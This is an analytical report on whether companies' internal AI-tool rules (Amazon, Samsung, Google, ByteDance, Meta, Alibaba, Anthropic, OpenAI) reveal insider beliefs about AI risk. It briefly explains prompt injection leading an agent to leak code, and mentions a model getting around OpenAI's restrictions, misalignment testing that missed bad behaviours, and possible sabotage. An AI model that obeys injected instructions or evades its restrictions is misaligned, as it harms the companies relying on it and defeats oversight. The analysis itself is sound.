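*Physicians don't always choose same treatment they'd recommend for patients* (Moyer, 2011) describes a case in which a patient with colon cancer could choose between two operations. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. After the simpler operation, the other 20% died within two years. After the alternative, 16% died, but some survivors had complications such as chronic diarrhoea. Among the 242 doctors who responded, 37.8% of those imagining themselves as the patient chose the operation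 with more deaths, but 24.5% of those advising a patient recommended it.

The other case concerned bird flu. Without treatment, 10% of infected people would die and 30% would need hospital care. A drug would reduce both figures, but it would kill 1% of the people who took it and permanently paralyse 4%. Among 698 doctors, 62.9% would refuse the drug for themselves, and 48.5% would advise a patient to refuse it.

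Every doctor who considered a given case saw the same figures, and chance alone determined who chose for themselves and who advised a patient. Secret knowledge can't explain why the choices and the advice differed, so the difference isn't evidence that doctors privately doubt the treatments they recommend. Ubel told Moyer that the doctors had weighed the pros and cons differently for themselves. The survey therefore separates doctors' values from their beliefs, which ordinary choices rarely do.

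The doctors' choices for themselves weren't necessarily wiser, either. In the cancer case, the operations differ only for the 4% of patients who would die after one and live with complications after the other. A doctor who would rather live with complications than die has no reason to pick the simpler operation, yet more than a third of the doctors picked it for themselves. Ubel expected doctors to be more dispassionate when advising patients, but he added that other biases, such as a surgeon's preference for surgery, could affect their advice.

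Later research on health workers also shows that people often don't act on their beliefs about what works. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* (2024) describes an Israeli survey on feeding tubes for people with advanced dementia. Many of the doctors thought the tubes prevented pneumonia, but over two-thirds wouldn't want one themselves. This may be because social norms, the workplace and patients' families influence what doctors do for patients but not what they choose for themselves.

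Health workers may also not use something for trivial reasons. *The Discrepancy Between Influenza Vaccine Recommendation and Uptake Among Healthcare Workers* (2026), a survey in China, found that 57% of health workers who had never had a flu vaccine said they had forgotten to get one, and only 14% said they thought it was ineffective.

Insiders are sometimes more willing to accept a treatment themselves than to recommend it. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* (2014), 7% of doctors would accept an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of benefit, but only 3% would recommend it to patients.

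### How company AI rules compare

The bankers' and fund managers' choices were informative because many individuals had made them with their own money, and researchers could compare these individuals with other people and check what happened afterward. The doctors' survey had no real stakes and no outcome to check, but random assignment gave it the best comparison. AI developers' rules for their staff fall short on most of these points.

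| | Bankers' homes | Fund managers' holdings | Doctors' choices | AI developers' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How many cases?** | 1,200 people, including comparison groups | Hundreds of managers | 940 doctors | A handful of companies |
| **Who decides?** | The individual | The individual, unless the employer requires a holding | The individual | Executives and departments |
| **Who bears the loss?** | Mostly the buyer | The manager, alongside customers | Nobody, because the cases are imaginary | The company and outsiders |
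| **What is the comparison?** | Analysts and lawyers | Managers who invest less or nothing | Doctors randomly given the other role | Other companies, which differ in many ways |
| **Is the outcome known?** | Yes, house prices crashed | Yes, from later returns | No, but the survey stated the odds | Mostly not |

With so few companies, coincidence is hard to rule out. If each of four developers had an even chance of adopting a strict rule for reasons unrelated to danger, all four would adopt it about 6% of the time. Companies also copy one another and take similar legal advice, which makes agreement even less surprising.

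Researchers can compare some of a developer's rules with those of banks and law firms, which use the same AI tools but lack the developer's inside knowledge. If a developer's rule on confidential data is no stricter than a typical bank's, the rule is not evidence that the developer knows something worse about the tool. This comparison is impossible for a model that only its developer can use.

Knowing the outcome is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. House prices eventually showed that the bankers had been wrong. But if a developer restricts a model and nothing bad happens, outsiders usually can't tell whether the restriction worked or the model was never dangerous. The developer also doesn't bear the whole loss from a mistake, as the bankers mostly did with their homes.

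Employees' personal choices would be a closer parallel to the bankers' choices about their own homes than company rules are. Researchers could ask several hundred engineers at AI developers whether they let coding agents run on their home computers, and compare their answers with those of programmers elsewhere. The comparison might reveal what insiders think about the risk of leaks and deleted files. It would reveal much less about catastrophic risks, because an engineer can't protect herself from a global disaster by keeping an AI agent off her laptop.

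### Sincere beliefs and correct beliefs

The securitisation managers seem to have sincerely believed in housing as an investment, since they bought more of it with their own money, but they were wrong. Likewise, letting engineers use a model freely may show that an AI developer's leaders are confident in it, and a costly pause can show that they are worried, but neither shows whether the model is safe.

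Insiders are more likely to be right when they get frequent feedback. A fund manager can compare her returns with a benchmark every month, and the Swedish managers' private investments modestly predicted performance. Feedback about nationwide housing crashes is much rarer, and Cheng and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that prominent traders didn't believe prices could fall everywhere at once.

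AI developers get plenty of feedback on bad code and some on leaks, so their rules about these problems probably rest on experience. They have had no comparable feedback on the catastrophes that safety frameworks address, so their conduct is a weaker guide to how likely those are. OpenAI's pause is an intermediate case, because the company had seen the model get around its restrictions but had to judge for itself how serious a later failure might be.

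Working close to a technology can also make people overconfident. Cheng and colleagues were particularly concerned about workplaces that encourage groupthink, and warned that changing bankers' pay might not be enough to prevent another crisis. Changing incentives may not be enough for AI developers either. Penalties for false statements can discourage a company from hiding its fears, but they do little if the company is sincerely overconfident. Finding that kind of error requires someone outside the company to test the model.

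## Reported rules on putting confidential data into chatbots

The best-known internal usage restrictions are meant to prevent leaks, and most date from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### The rules of 2023

In December 2022, Amazon employees were asking on Slack whether they could use ChatGPT for work, according to Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023). Gizmodo's *Amazon Warns Employees to Beware of ChatGPT* quotes a company lawyer telling them not to share "any Amazon confidential information (including Amazon code you are working on)". She explained that their inputs might become training data for a later version of ChatGPT, whose answers could then resemble Amazon's confidential information.

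Futurism relayed her more alarming remark that she had already seen ChatGPT produce text close to internal Amazon material. This is weak evidence that staff had leaked anything. ChatGPT had been public for only weeks, and most of its training text dated from before 2022. The resemblance more likely came from public code, or from the limited number of ways to write a common function.

Amazon's rule restricted the data employees could enter into ChatGPT, but not their use of the tool itself. Later that January, Business Insider's *Amazon employees are already using ChatGPT for software coding* (2023) reported that employees were still using it to write software and had found that it could answer difficult questions from cloud customers. By June, Amazon had confirmed to Reuters that it had set up "guardrails" on chatbots. It had also urged engineers who wanted a coding assistant to use its own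 software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google advises employees not to enter internal information into AI chatbots* (2023).

Samsung went further, banning such tools from its own devices and internal networks after its engineers entered source code into ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) covered the ban on 2 May, after Bloomberg obtained the memo. Samsung worried that it couldn't retrieve or delete data on another company's servers and that other users might see that data. It called the ban temporary, and in November it unveiled its own model, Gauss.

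Two weeks after Samsung's limits became public, the Wall Street Journal reported Apple's, citing an internal document and unnamed sources. According to Fortune's (2023) summary, Apple feared that employees would accidentally upload confidential information. It restricted some workers' use of ChatGPT and asked staff not to use Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Apple did not immediately comment. In 2024 it built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software, which gives little reason to think it had ever considered the chatbot too dangerous for the public.

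In February 2023, before Bard's launch and four months before the June advice, Google told staff who were testing Bard not to give it internal information, according to NYSSCPA's *Google Warns Employees About Using Chatbots* (2023). The June advice also discouraged direct use of chatbot-written code, more out of concern for quality than secrecy. Google has probably relaxed that part since. In October 2024, its chief executive said that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.

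CNBC reported in November 2023 that Microsoft had blocked its staff from using ChatGPT, despite having invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Microsoft cited security and data concerns in an internal notice. It soon restored access and said it had mistakenly turned the block on for everyone while testing its controls. If that explanation is right, the block is not evidence of what Microsoft believed about ChatGPT.

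### How data escapes from a chatbot

The simplest way confidential data can be exposed through a chatbot is that somebody reads it. When Bard launched in March 2023, Google's privacy notice told users that human reviewers would "read, annotate, and process" their conversations. Huffman (2023) copied the notice into his blog post *Chatbot Terms of Service*. Google disconnected each conversation from the user's account before a reviewer saw it. That protects the user's identity better than a company's secrets, because a reviewer can still read a product plan without knowing who pasted it.

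Storage creates a second risk, since anything on a server can be stolen or accidentally exposed. Google kept Bard conversations for up to 18 months by default. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the same default applies to Gemini, Bard's successor, but chats seen by reviewers can stay on file for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Turning off the "Keep activity" setting keeps future chats out of model training unless the user submits feedback. Google still holds those chats for 72 hours and may have people review them for safety reasons.

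Amazon's lawyer was worried about leaks through training. A language model learns by adjusting its weights until it can predict the next word in its training text. If a passage is distinctive or appears many times, the model may memorise it, which means it can continue the passage word for word when someone types the beginning. For a rival to get Amazon's code this way, OpenAI would have to train on the right conversation, the model would have to memorise the code, and someone would have to enter a prompt that reproduced it. Each step is possible, but a memo pasted once into one chat is less likely to resurface than a passage copied all over the internet, so the reviewer and the stored copy are more immediate worries.

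Bugs have also exposed information from users' chats. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT's history feature offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations, as TechSpot noted in its coverage of Google's warning. That September, Bard conversations began appearing in Google's search results. *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results* (Willison, 2023) explains that users had chosen to let anyone with the link read these conversations, but Google had failed to mark the pages as off limits to search engines.

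AI agents have since created ways for confidential data to leak without anyone pasting it into a chatbot. Google now warns that Gemini may unexpectedly share a user's data with third parties while carrying out a task. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If the agent can read a company's code and send messages, a hidden instruction may be enough to make it leak the code.

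### What business contracts changed

In April 2023, OpenAI announced that it would let ordinary users opt out of having their chats used for training and would opt business subscribers out automatically. Hetzner wrote that Google similarly sold more expensive business versions of Bard that did not feed customers' data into public models. Gemini users with work or school accounts may also have different data terms from other users.

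Contracts of this kind can bar the supplier from training on the customer's data and can limit human review of it. But the supplier still receives the text and usually stores it for a time, so a break-in or a bug can expose it, and the customer has to trust the supplier to honor the contract.

They also protect only the employees who use them. In a survey of 12,000 people that NYSSCPA cited, 43% of professionals were using AI tools in January 2023, and 70% of those who used ChatGPT at work hadn't told their bosses. A rule that many employees quietly ignore reduces the company's productivity less than it appears to, so it is weaker evidence of how much the company worries.

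Business contracts make the broader rules easier to interpret. In early 2023, a company that wanted to protect its secrets had few alternatives to restricting ChatGPT. Once a business version came out, it could forbid personal accounts and pay for accounts with contractual data protections. A company that still bans the tool entirely either thinks the contract is inadequate or has another motive, such as cost or competition.

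### ByteDance's rule of November 2026

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, develops its own AI models in a division called Seed. In early November 2026 it began blocking outside AI tools from all its "L4" code repositories and from L4 documents in Feishu, its workplace software. Of these tools, most reports named Claude and Codex. Employees who had bought their own accounts could no longer use them on this material.

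ByteDance had circulated the notice the week before, and it then leaked, according to 凤凰网's *消息称字节将大面积限制员工使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026). The rule is narrower than some headlines. 东方财富网's *字节跳动据悉限制使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026) noted an exemption for some of Seed's work. 每经网's *字节跳动限制外部AI工具访问内部资料* (2026) cited an unnamed insider who said staff could still use personal accounts for publicly available work information and in their private lives.

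Press accounts are internally inconsistent about what L4 means. ITBear's *字节跳动收紧内部AI权限* (2026) and Wu's *ByteDance reportedly tightens access to Claude and Codex* (2026) both explain it as a job grade, roughly that of a team leader. But Hong Dingkun, ByteDance's vice president of technology, defended the rule by telling staff that a leak of content at L3 or above would have very serious consequences. He was evidently referring to the material's sensitivity, and a sensitivity scale would also better fit a rule about documents.

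If so, the rule is narrower than the reason for it. Hong thought an L3 leak would be very serious, but the reported block starts at L4. Perhaps another policy covers L3, or ByteDance judged that the help its engineers get from outside tools is worth some risk at that level. Wu reports that the company is introducing the restrictions in phases, so the threshold may also change.

Employees suspected that the ban was really meant to make them use ByteDance's own AI products. Hong denied this, saying that banning the alternatives doesn't work well as a way to promote a product.

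The company's record gives the employees some reason for doubt. In May 2025, its security department cited possible data leaks in announcing that it would phase out outside coding tools such as Cursor and Windsurf from 30 June and require staff to use ByteDance's own Trae, according to TMTPost's *ByteDance to Ban Third-Party AI Coding Tools, Promotes In-House Trae IDE* (2025). In March 2026, the security team listed prompt injection, data theft and malicious plugins among the dangers of OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents. It told staff to keep such tools out of core production systems and steered them towards an in-house service called ByteClaw, TechNode (2026) reported. A company would offer an in-house replacement if it wanted to promote its products, but also if it wanted to keep its data in-house and its engineers productive.

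Hong's denial of a commercial motive is plausible for the November rule, because the rule let staff keep using Claude on public information. A company trying mainly to win users for its own tools would have little reason to allow that. ByteDance also could not easily have solved the confidentiality problem with a business contract, at least for Claude, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in September 2025. Still, it's impossible to rule out a commercial motive that also favoured the rule.

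Distillation is a less likely explanation. ByteDance has restricted the use of rivals' outputs in its training data since 2023, according to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, and 快科技's *字节跳动被指限制员工使用外部AI 知情人士回应* (2026) describes technical checks to enforce the ban. But the November rule controls what outside tools can read, while preventing distillation requires controlling how their answers are used. The rule also exempts Seed, the division that trains the models, where a company worried about distillation would restrict use first.

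### Why these rules say little about catastrophe

Banks have the same kind of rule. By mid-2023, JPMorgan and Bank of America had restricted ChatGPT, and Deutsche Bank had its own guardrails. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities took that step in March 2026. Some notices only required staff to get approval before using it, while one source said a ban extended to the families of military personnel. The worry was that OpenClaw needs broad access to private data and can communicate with the outside world.

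An AI developer's rule against putting confidential data into chatbots shouldn't be taken as a sign that its leaders fear a misaligned AI, since nobody draws that conclusion when a bank has the same rule. This is why such a rule barely changed the observer's confidence in the earlier worked example.

The pattern of the 2023 rules fits ordinary concern about secrets better than it fits private knowledge among AI developers of a more serious danger. If such knowledge had shaped the rules, the companies that knew most about language models should have been the strictest. But Google and Amazon told staff to keep certain data out of chatbots, while Samsung, which had much less experience building them, banned the tools from its devices. Four or five companies are too few to prove anything, and Samsung had just suffered a leak, which could explain its ban.

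The rules support the more modest conclusion that these companies did not trust an outside supplier with their most valuable information. But this concern was no secret, as OpenAI itself was asking users not to share sensitive information with ChatGPT.

### The charge of hypocrisy against Google

Google attracted more criticism than the other companies because its advice covered a product that it was urging everyone else to try. TechRadar's *Google warning its own staff about chatbots may be a bad sign* contrasted the advice with Google's "massive push" for a bigger market share. Inquirer Technology's *Google warns employees not to use code from its Bard chatbot* (2023) said that Google prohibited its employees from using Bard, which went well beyond what Reuters had reported. But the article also noted that Google and OpenAI had been open with users about their products' limits.

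The charge is true only if Google told the public that something was safe while telling its staff that it wasn't. Readers can compare the two sets of instructions by date.

| Date | What Google told staff | What Google told the public |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Testers should not give Bard internal information | Bard was not yet public |
| March 2023 | No known change | Leave out information that could identify you or others |
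| June 2023 | Keep confidential material out of chatbots, and avoid using their code directly | Leave out confidential or sensitive information |
| November 2023 | No known change | Leave out confidential information and anything you wouldn't want a reviewer to see |
| October 2026 | No known change | Much the same as in November 2023 |

Google had publicly warned about confidential data by the start of June, about two weeks before Reuters published its story. The November wording, which MSPoweruser called a "dire warning", mostly restated the June one, and Google was still using it the following April (Google, 2024).

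The critics have a better case about spring 2023. In Bard's launch notice, Google said that human reviewers might read conversations and asked users to leave out information that could identify them. Its own testers had already been told to keep internal information out as well. A small business that pasted its accounts into Bard that April could have learned from the notice that strangers might read them, but it would have had to work out for itself that it should leave them out. It is hard to tell from outside whether this was hypocrisy or slow drafting.

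The advice about code is also awkward for Google, which updated Bard's programming abilities in the same month. The company's defence that Bard still helped programmers is reasonable, within limits. A faulty line of code can do far more harm at Google than in a student's project, so Google could consider errors equally likely in both cases and still set a stricter rule for its own engineers.

The remaining difference is in prominence, since Google promoted Bard heavily and put the warning in a privacy notice that few people would read. Hetzner asked how customers could trust Bard with their secrets, and Google told the public not to, at least in the free version.

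## Reported limits on rivals' AI tools

Rules about what staff may paste into a chatbot mostly protect secrets. An AI developer that restricts a competitor's coding agent may also be protecting its own product, budget or legal position. Most known restrictions of this kind date from 2025 and 2026, when Claude Code and Codex became popular with programmers, including those at companies that sell their own coding tools.

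### Google

In June 2025, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google, told the company's software engineers by email to use only Google's own AI models for coding. Engineers could ask their managers for permission to use outside AI tools, but only for non-coding work. Some headlines, such as TelecomLive's *Google tells software engineers that they need permission to…*, made the rule sound milder than it was.

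The Mainstream's *Google Restricts Engineers from Using External AI Coding Tools* (2025) linked the rule to protecting sensitive data. It also noted that Google had launched an in-house coding platform, Cider, the month before, and that only about half of Cider's users opened it every week. Both articles rely on Business Insider, which spoke to people familiar with the email.

A former employee told Bloomberg that Google was still barring most employees from Claude Code and Codex in April 2026 because of security concerns. Staff could request an exception if they had a business case. Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* quotes the article, including its report that some teams at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, were using Claude Code. Three former employees confirmed this, and one of them argued that the best engineers should have the best tool, regardless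 of who makes it.

One of those teams was working on Gemini, Google's main AI model. The team's code is among the most valuable that Google owns, so its exemption suggests that Google's overriding fear was not that Claude Code would leak secrets. Google probably considered the security risk real but worth taking where a better tool would help most. The rule also hindered everyone else, since engineers who tried the internal tools often ran into limits on computing power.

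Google has since relaxed the rule. *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Google gave more engineers access to Claude Opus 5 in September 2026. A spokesperson confirmed that engineers could use some outside models for specialised work. They must use Claude through Antigravity, Google's own development platform, and each has a quota. Antigravity presumably makes it easier for Google to see what Claude does. But requiring it also keeps engineers on a Google product, and the quotas may simply be meant to limit spending.

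### Amazon

Amazon was more open about wanting to promote its own tool. In November 2025, two senior vice presidents posted a memo that recommended Kiro, its AI coding tool, and said that Amazon did "not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools". They also asked engineers for feedback to improve Kiro. The memo didn't affect existing tools, so it wasn't quite a ban. The evidence for it is unusually good because Reuters saw the text and Amazon confirmed it (*Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors’, memo shows*).

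A month earlier, Amazon had labelled Codex "Do Not Use" after assessing it for about six months. Reuters didn't report what Amazon found, though an assessment that long could well have turned up security problems. Amazon briefly gave Claude Code the same label, but reversed the decision after a reporter asked about it. Amazon would presumably have kept the label if it had found a serious security problem, so Claude Code's label was probably either a mistake or a preference that Amazon didn't want to defend in public.

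By February 2026, Amazon's engineers needed formal approval to use Claude Code on production code, the software behind live products. About 1,500 employees backed a call on an internal forum for the company to adopt the tool, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026). TechRepublic described Amazon's position as mainly about security and compliance, but it didn't quote anyone at Amazon giving that reason.

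Amazon can't have considered Claude too dangerous to write production code. Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* reports that Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Amazon was restricting the software around the model, which determines what files an agent can open, which commands it can run and where the data goes. Its security team may have had good reasons to prefer Amazon's own version of that software, but the company also had a commercial interest in Kiro's success.

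Amazon relented in May 2026, when Jim Haughwout, the vice president in charge of its software-building tools, told staff they could now use Claude Code and, a week later, Codex. Both would run on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson who said Amazon was adding the tools now that both ran on its cloud.

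That would be a good explanation if Amazon had been worried about code leaving its own servers, but it works less well for Claude Code. Amazon's engineers already had to promote Claude Code to Bedrock customers in February, when they still needed approval to use it themselves. Commercial motives fit the timing at least as well. Amazon said about 70% of its software engineers were using Kiro in February and 83% of engineers in May, so by May it had less to fear from competition.

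Amazon now seems less attached to having a preferred tool. In October 2026 it revised its description of a software engineer's job. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presented the change as putting outcomes ahead of "which tools are used".

### Meta and accidental distillation

Meta's limits on Claude Code and Codex, which became public in June 2026, come from a worry that the tools' answers could end up training Meta's own models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Companies often do it on purpose because it is cheap, but a company that builds coding models can also do it by accident.

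Suppose an engineer at Meta asks Claude Code to write a thousand programming exercises with solutions, and a colleague later uses them to train Meta's own coding assistant, MetaCode. MetaCode will then learn to solve problems partly by imitating Claude. The same thing can happen if engineers use Claude to write ordinary software and Meta trains MetaCode on all its internal code. Claude-written code looks much like any other code, so it would be hard to filter out unless engineers had labelled it.

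This risks a breach of contract because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*. A customer that breaks the terms could be sued or lose access to the tools. Intent may not matter much, since the supplier would be objecting that its outputs helped to train a rival.

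A supplier may spend heavily on an ability that a rival then copies at a fraction of the cost, while the rival risks angering a company whose tools its engineers still need. Meta was in a particularly weak position because it relied on Anthropic and OpenAI for coding tools, and Google had capped Meta's use of Gemini, citing a lack of capacity. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) describes Meta as having to use its rivals' tools while trying not to copy them.

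The Information first reported the restrictions after reviewing Meta's internal guidelines. The guidelines set strict limits on how engineers in Meta's applied AI engineering division could use rivals' AI tools. A memo told teams to pause some tasks in case the tools' output got into Meta's training data, which it warned could trigger "serious escalations with partner companies". Meta also barred engineers from using AI outputs to create test tasks or analyse code. Restricting test tasks makes sense because developers use them to train and evaluate coding models.

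This explanation is more convincing than one prepared for the press because it comes from documents written for staff. Publicly, Meta said that it had clear rules for the responsible use of AI tools. Cost was also a concern, as the company was on course to spend billions of dollars on internal AI use in 2026. But a company that mainly wanted to save money would have limited every heavy user, not just the division building a competing product. ByteDance's rule does the opposite and exempts some of its model builders.

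Google let people working on Gemini use Claude Code, so it seems to have judged the danger differently from Meta or to have had better controls. Meta was worried about distillation, meaning that its own model would learn too much from Claude and Codex, which implies a fairly high opinion of both tools. The Decoder called the halt to some of the work temporary, and there is no known change to the wider limits.

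### Alibaba

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, banned its staff from using Claude Code at work from 10 July 2026. The immediate cause was developers' discovery a few days earlier that Claude Code had been checking users' time zones and proxy settings, which can help show where someone is, and adding subtle markers to the prompts it sent to Anthropic. The markers could identify users in China or at Chinese AI labs.

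In an internal notice, Alibaba said that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and that it had added the tool to its list of "high-risk software with security vulnerabilities". *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes the notice. It appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, so the source is well placed but not independent. A separate Reuters story, which relied on one person familiar with the order, said Alibaba was telling employees to use its own coding platform, Qoder. Alibaba didn't immediately comment to either outlet.

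According to Hsiao (2026), in *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns*, Alibaba also told staff to remove Claude models from company computers. The models run on remote servers, so this presumably meant the software that connects to them.

The security reason has a solid basis, because Claude Code contained tracking code that Anthropic hadn't told users about. Calling it a "back door" is a stretch, since the term usually means a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system, and developers had found something narrower. Still, a company that finds one hidden function in a program with access to the company's source code can reasonably wonder whether there are others.

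Alibaba had other reasons to act. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, notes that Anthropic had accused Alibaba the previous month of the largest known distillation attack on its models. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, said the markers were an experiment begun in March to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. If Alibaba's engineers had kept using the tool, the markers might have given Anthropic more evidence for its accusation.

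Alibaba also gave up less by imposing the ban than an American company would have. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) points out that Alibaba's engineers could have lost access at any time under Anthropic's existing bar on Chinese companies. Shihipar said Anthropic had been planning to remove the feature anyway, but there is no known sign that Alibaba has lifted the ban. Alibaba objected to Anthropic's conduct as a supplier, and the notice did not address whether Claude might misbehave on its own.

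### Microsoft and DeepSeek

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company worrying about where data goes. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) hearing on 8 May that Microsoft didn't allow employees to use the app made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Smith's reasons, as Alper reported for Reuters, were that data could go back to China and that the app could produce content people would associate with Chinese propaganda. Microsoft also kept the app out of its own app store.

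A senior executive's public testimony to Congress is better evidence than an anonymous leak that a rule exists, but it is less reliable evidence of the motive. The hearing was about competing with China, so Smith's audience would welcome the ban, and Microsoft's staff had plenty of other AI tools.

At the time, Microsoft was selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model through Azure, its cloud service. Digital Watch's *Microsoft bans DeepSeek app for staff use* explains that the company saw no contradiction. DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to servers in China, where Chinese intelligence laws apply, but R1 is free to download, so customers can run it elsewhere without sending data to DeepSeek.

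That answers Smith's first reason but not his second, because a model trained to give slanted answers will give them on any server. Microsoft has treated this as a fault that it can reduce with further training. In June 2026 it was considering a DeepSeek model as a cheaper option in Copilot Cowork, one of its AI products for office work. Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) reported that Microsoft would host the model on Azure and had adjusted it to reduce bias. Microsoft is not known to have changed the ban on the app.

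### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent platform that worried ByteDance's security team, is free, open-source software that acts on a user's computer. In February 2026, Wired reported that a Meta executive had told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. He thought it was unpredictable and could cause a privacy breach. Managers at several smaller technology companies gave similar orders.

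The Meta executive spoke anonymously and described an instruction to his own team, so the report doesn't establish a company-wide ban. It's also unclear how long the order lasted. But his reason was at least partly about what an AI agent might do without being told to, a concern that doesn't appear in any of the reported reasons for limiting Claude Code or Codex.

### Telling the motives apart

A company that sells its own coding tool has a commercial reason to restrict rivals' tools, and it can usually cite security too. Comparing it with companies that had some of the same motives but behaved differently helps separate the two reasons.

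In early 2026, Microsoft asked its engineers to test Claude Code alongside its own GitHub Copilot and report how they compared, according to TelecomLive's *Amazon does not allow employees to use the AI tool*. Microsoft has as much code to protect as Amazon and also sells a competing product. Its request suggests that a company could understand Claude Code's security risks and still let its engineers use it.

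The comparison also shows that companies don't always restrict tools that compete with their own. Microsoft may have wanted its engineers to learn what Claude Code did better, while Amazon may have thought Kiro was too new to compete. But a trial differs from unlimited use on live products, and Microsoft may have had safeguards or contract terms that Amazon lacked. The case therefore weakens the security explanation for Amazon's rule but doesn't rule it out.

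Uber is a useful comparison because it has no competing in-house model to promote or to protect from contamination by Claude's outputs. It still limits employees to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, a figure the company confirmed. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber had used up its AI budget early in the year.

Uber's cap is mainly meant to limit spending. Employees can use the tools for any work until the allowance runs out, and spending on one tool doesn't reduce the allowance for another. Google's quotas for Claude look similar. Meta's ban on AI-written test tasks looks different because it would apply even if Claude Code were free.

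| Company and tool | Reason given or reported | Motives that fit best | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Claude Code and Codex | Security | Security and promotion of its own tools | Claude more widely available since September 2026, with quotas |
| Amazon: Claude Code and Codex | Support for Kiro | Promotion of its own tool, perhaps with some concern about security and data location | Both tools available since May 2026 |
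| Meta: Claude Code and Codex | Rivals' outputs in training data | Distillation and contract terms, then cost | No known change since June 2026 |
| Alibaba: Claude Code | Hidden tracking code | Security, perhaps with legal exposure and promotion of Qoder | No known change since July 2026 |
| Microsoft: DeepSeek app | Data going to China, and propaganda | Data location | No known change |
| Meta (one team): OpenClaw | Unpredictable behaviour and privacy | Security | Unclear |
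| Uber: coding agents | Cost | Cost | In force in June 2026 |

### Which limits bear on safety

Security is a more credible reason for these limits than Amazon's critics or Google's frustrated engineers might allow. A coding agent often works with the permissions of the employee who runs it, so a flaw in the agent can expose everything the employee can access. At Google or Amazon, that may include software that millions of people depend on. Alibaba's engineers had been using a tool with hidden code, and nobody outside Anthropic seems to have noticed for about three months. Risks like these give a company a real reason to want to check such a program before its staff use it.

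In that ordinary sense, the limits at Google and Alibaba are evidence of beliefs about safety, and Amazon's may be too. They show that the companies didn't fully trust a supplier's software on their own machines. People who study catastrophic risk will care more about whether the companies distrusted the AI model inside that software.

Whether a company lets staff use the same model in another way is a good test of whether it distrusts the model or only the software around it. Amazon's engineers could use Claude models through Kiro all along, and Google's can now use Claude through Antigravity. Microsoft banned an app but sold the model behind it. It would have been strange for these companies to keep the models and replace only the software if they had believed the models might sabotage their work.

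The test is imperfect because a company that controls the surrounding software can record what a model does and block dangerous commands, which would help against a misaligned model as well as a careless supplier. But no one at Google, Amazon or Microsoft is reported to have cited misalignment, and ordinary security concerns are enough to explain the choice.

Meta's limits on Claude Code and Codex are even weaker evidence about safety, since they would make just as much sense if both tools were harmless. The OpenClaw order is the most likely to reflect a belief about how AI behaves. OpenClaw was free and didn't compete directly with a Meta product, so cost and rivalry are unlikely explanations, and the executive said he found it unpredictable. But small companies with no frontier models reached the same conclusion, apparently from public information: OpenClaw was new software that requested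 access to almost everything on a laptop. The order therefore doesn't suggest that Meta knew something about AI agents that the public didn't.

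## Delays and pauses in staff use of a developer's own models

Most of the motives behind the limits on Claude Code and Codex do not apply when a developer keeps its staff from using its own model. Anthropic restricted one of its own models for a day in February 2026, and OpenAI did so repeatedly between the spring and the autumn. Both companies said they were worried about how the models might behave.

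### Anthropic's 24-hour delay

Anthropic delayed its engineers' access to Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours, until 24 February, while a small group tested it for signs of misalignment. Anthropic did this because it saw a risk, not because an incident had occurred.

The delay disrupted Anthropic's work very little, since most staff waited one extra day for a tool they had never used. Accepting such a small disruption shows that Anthropic thought its model might be dangerous enough to check, but not that it thought sabotage was likely.

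The group evidently found nothing serious enough to postpone the launch further, and Anthropic later admitted that the tests had missed the worst behaviours. Testers can run many short tests in a day, but they can't watch a model work on real projects for weeks. Anthropic may have chosen 24 hours because it overestimated how much the tests would reveal. If so, the length of the delay reflects a mistaken belief about testing as much as a belief about the model.

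Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic also dropped its public commitment to pause development that February. In the same month, the company added a much smaller precaution for its own staff.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's first known pause of 2026 involved a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, as OpenAI had announced in May. A limited number of staff were using it under monitoring.

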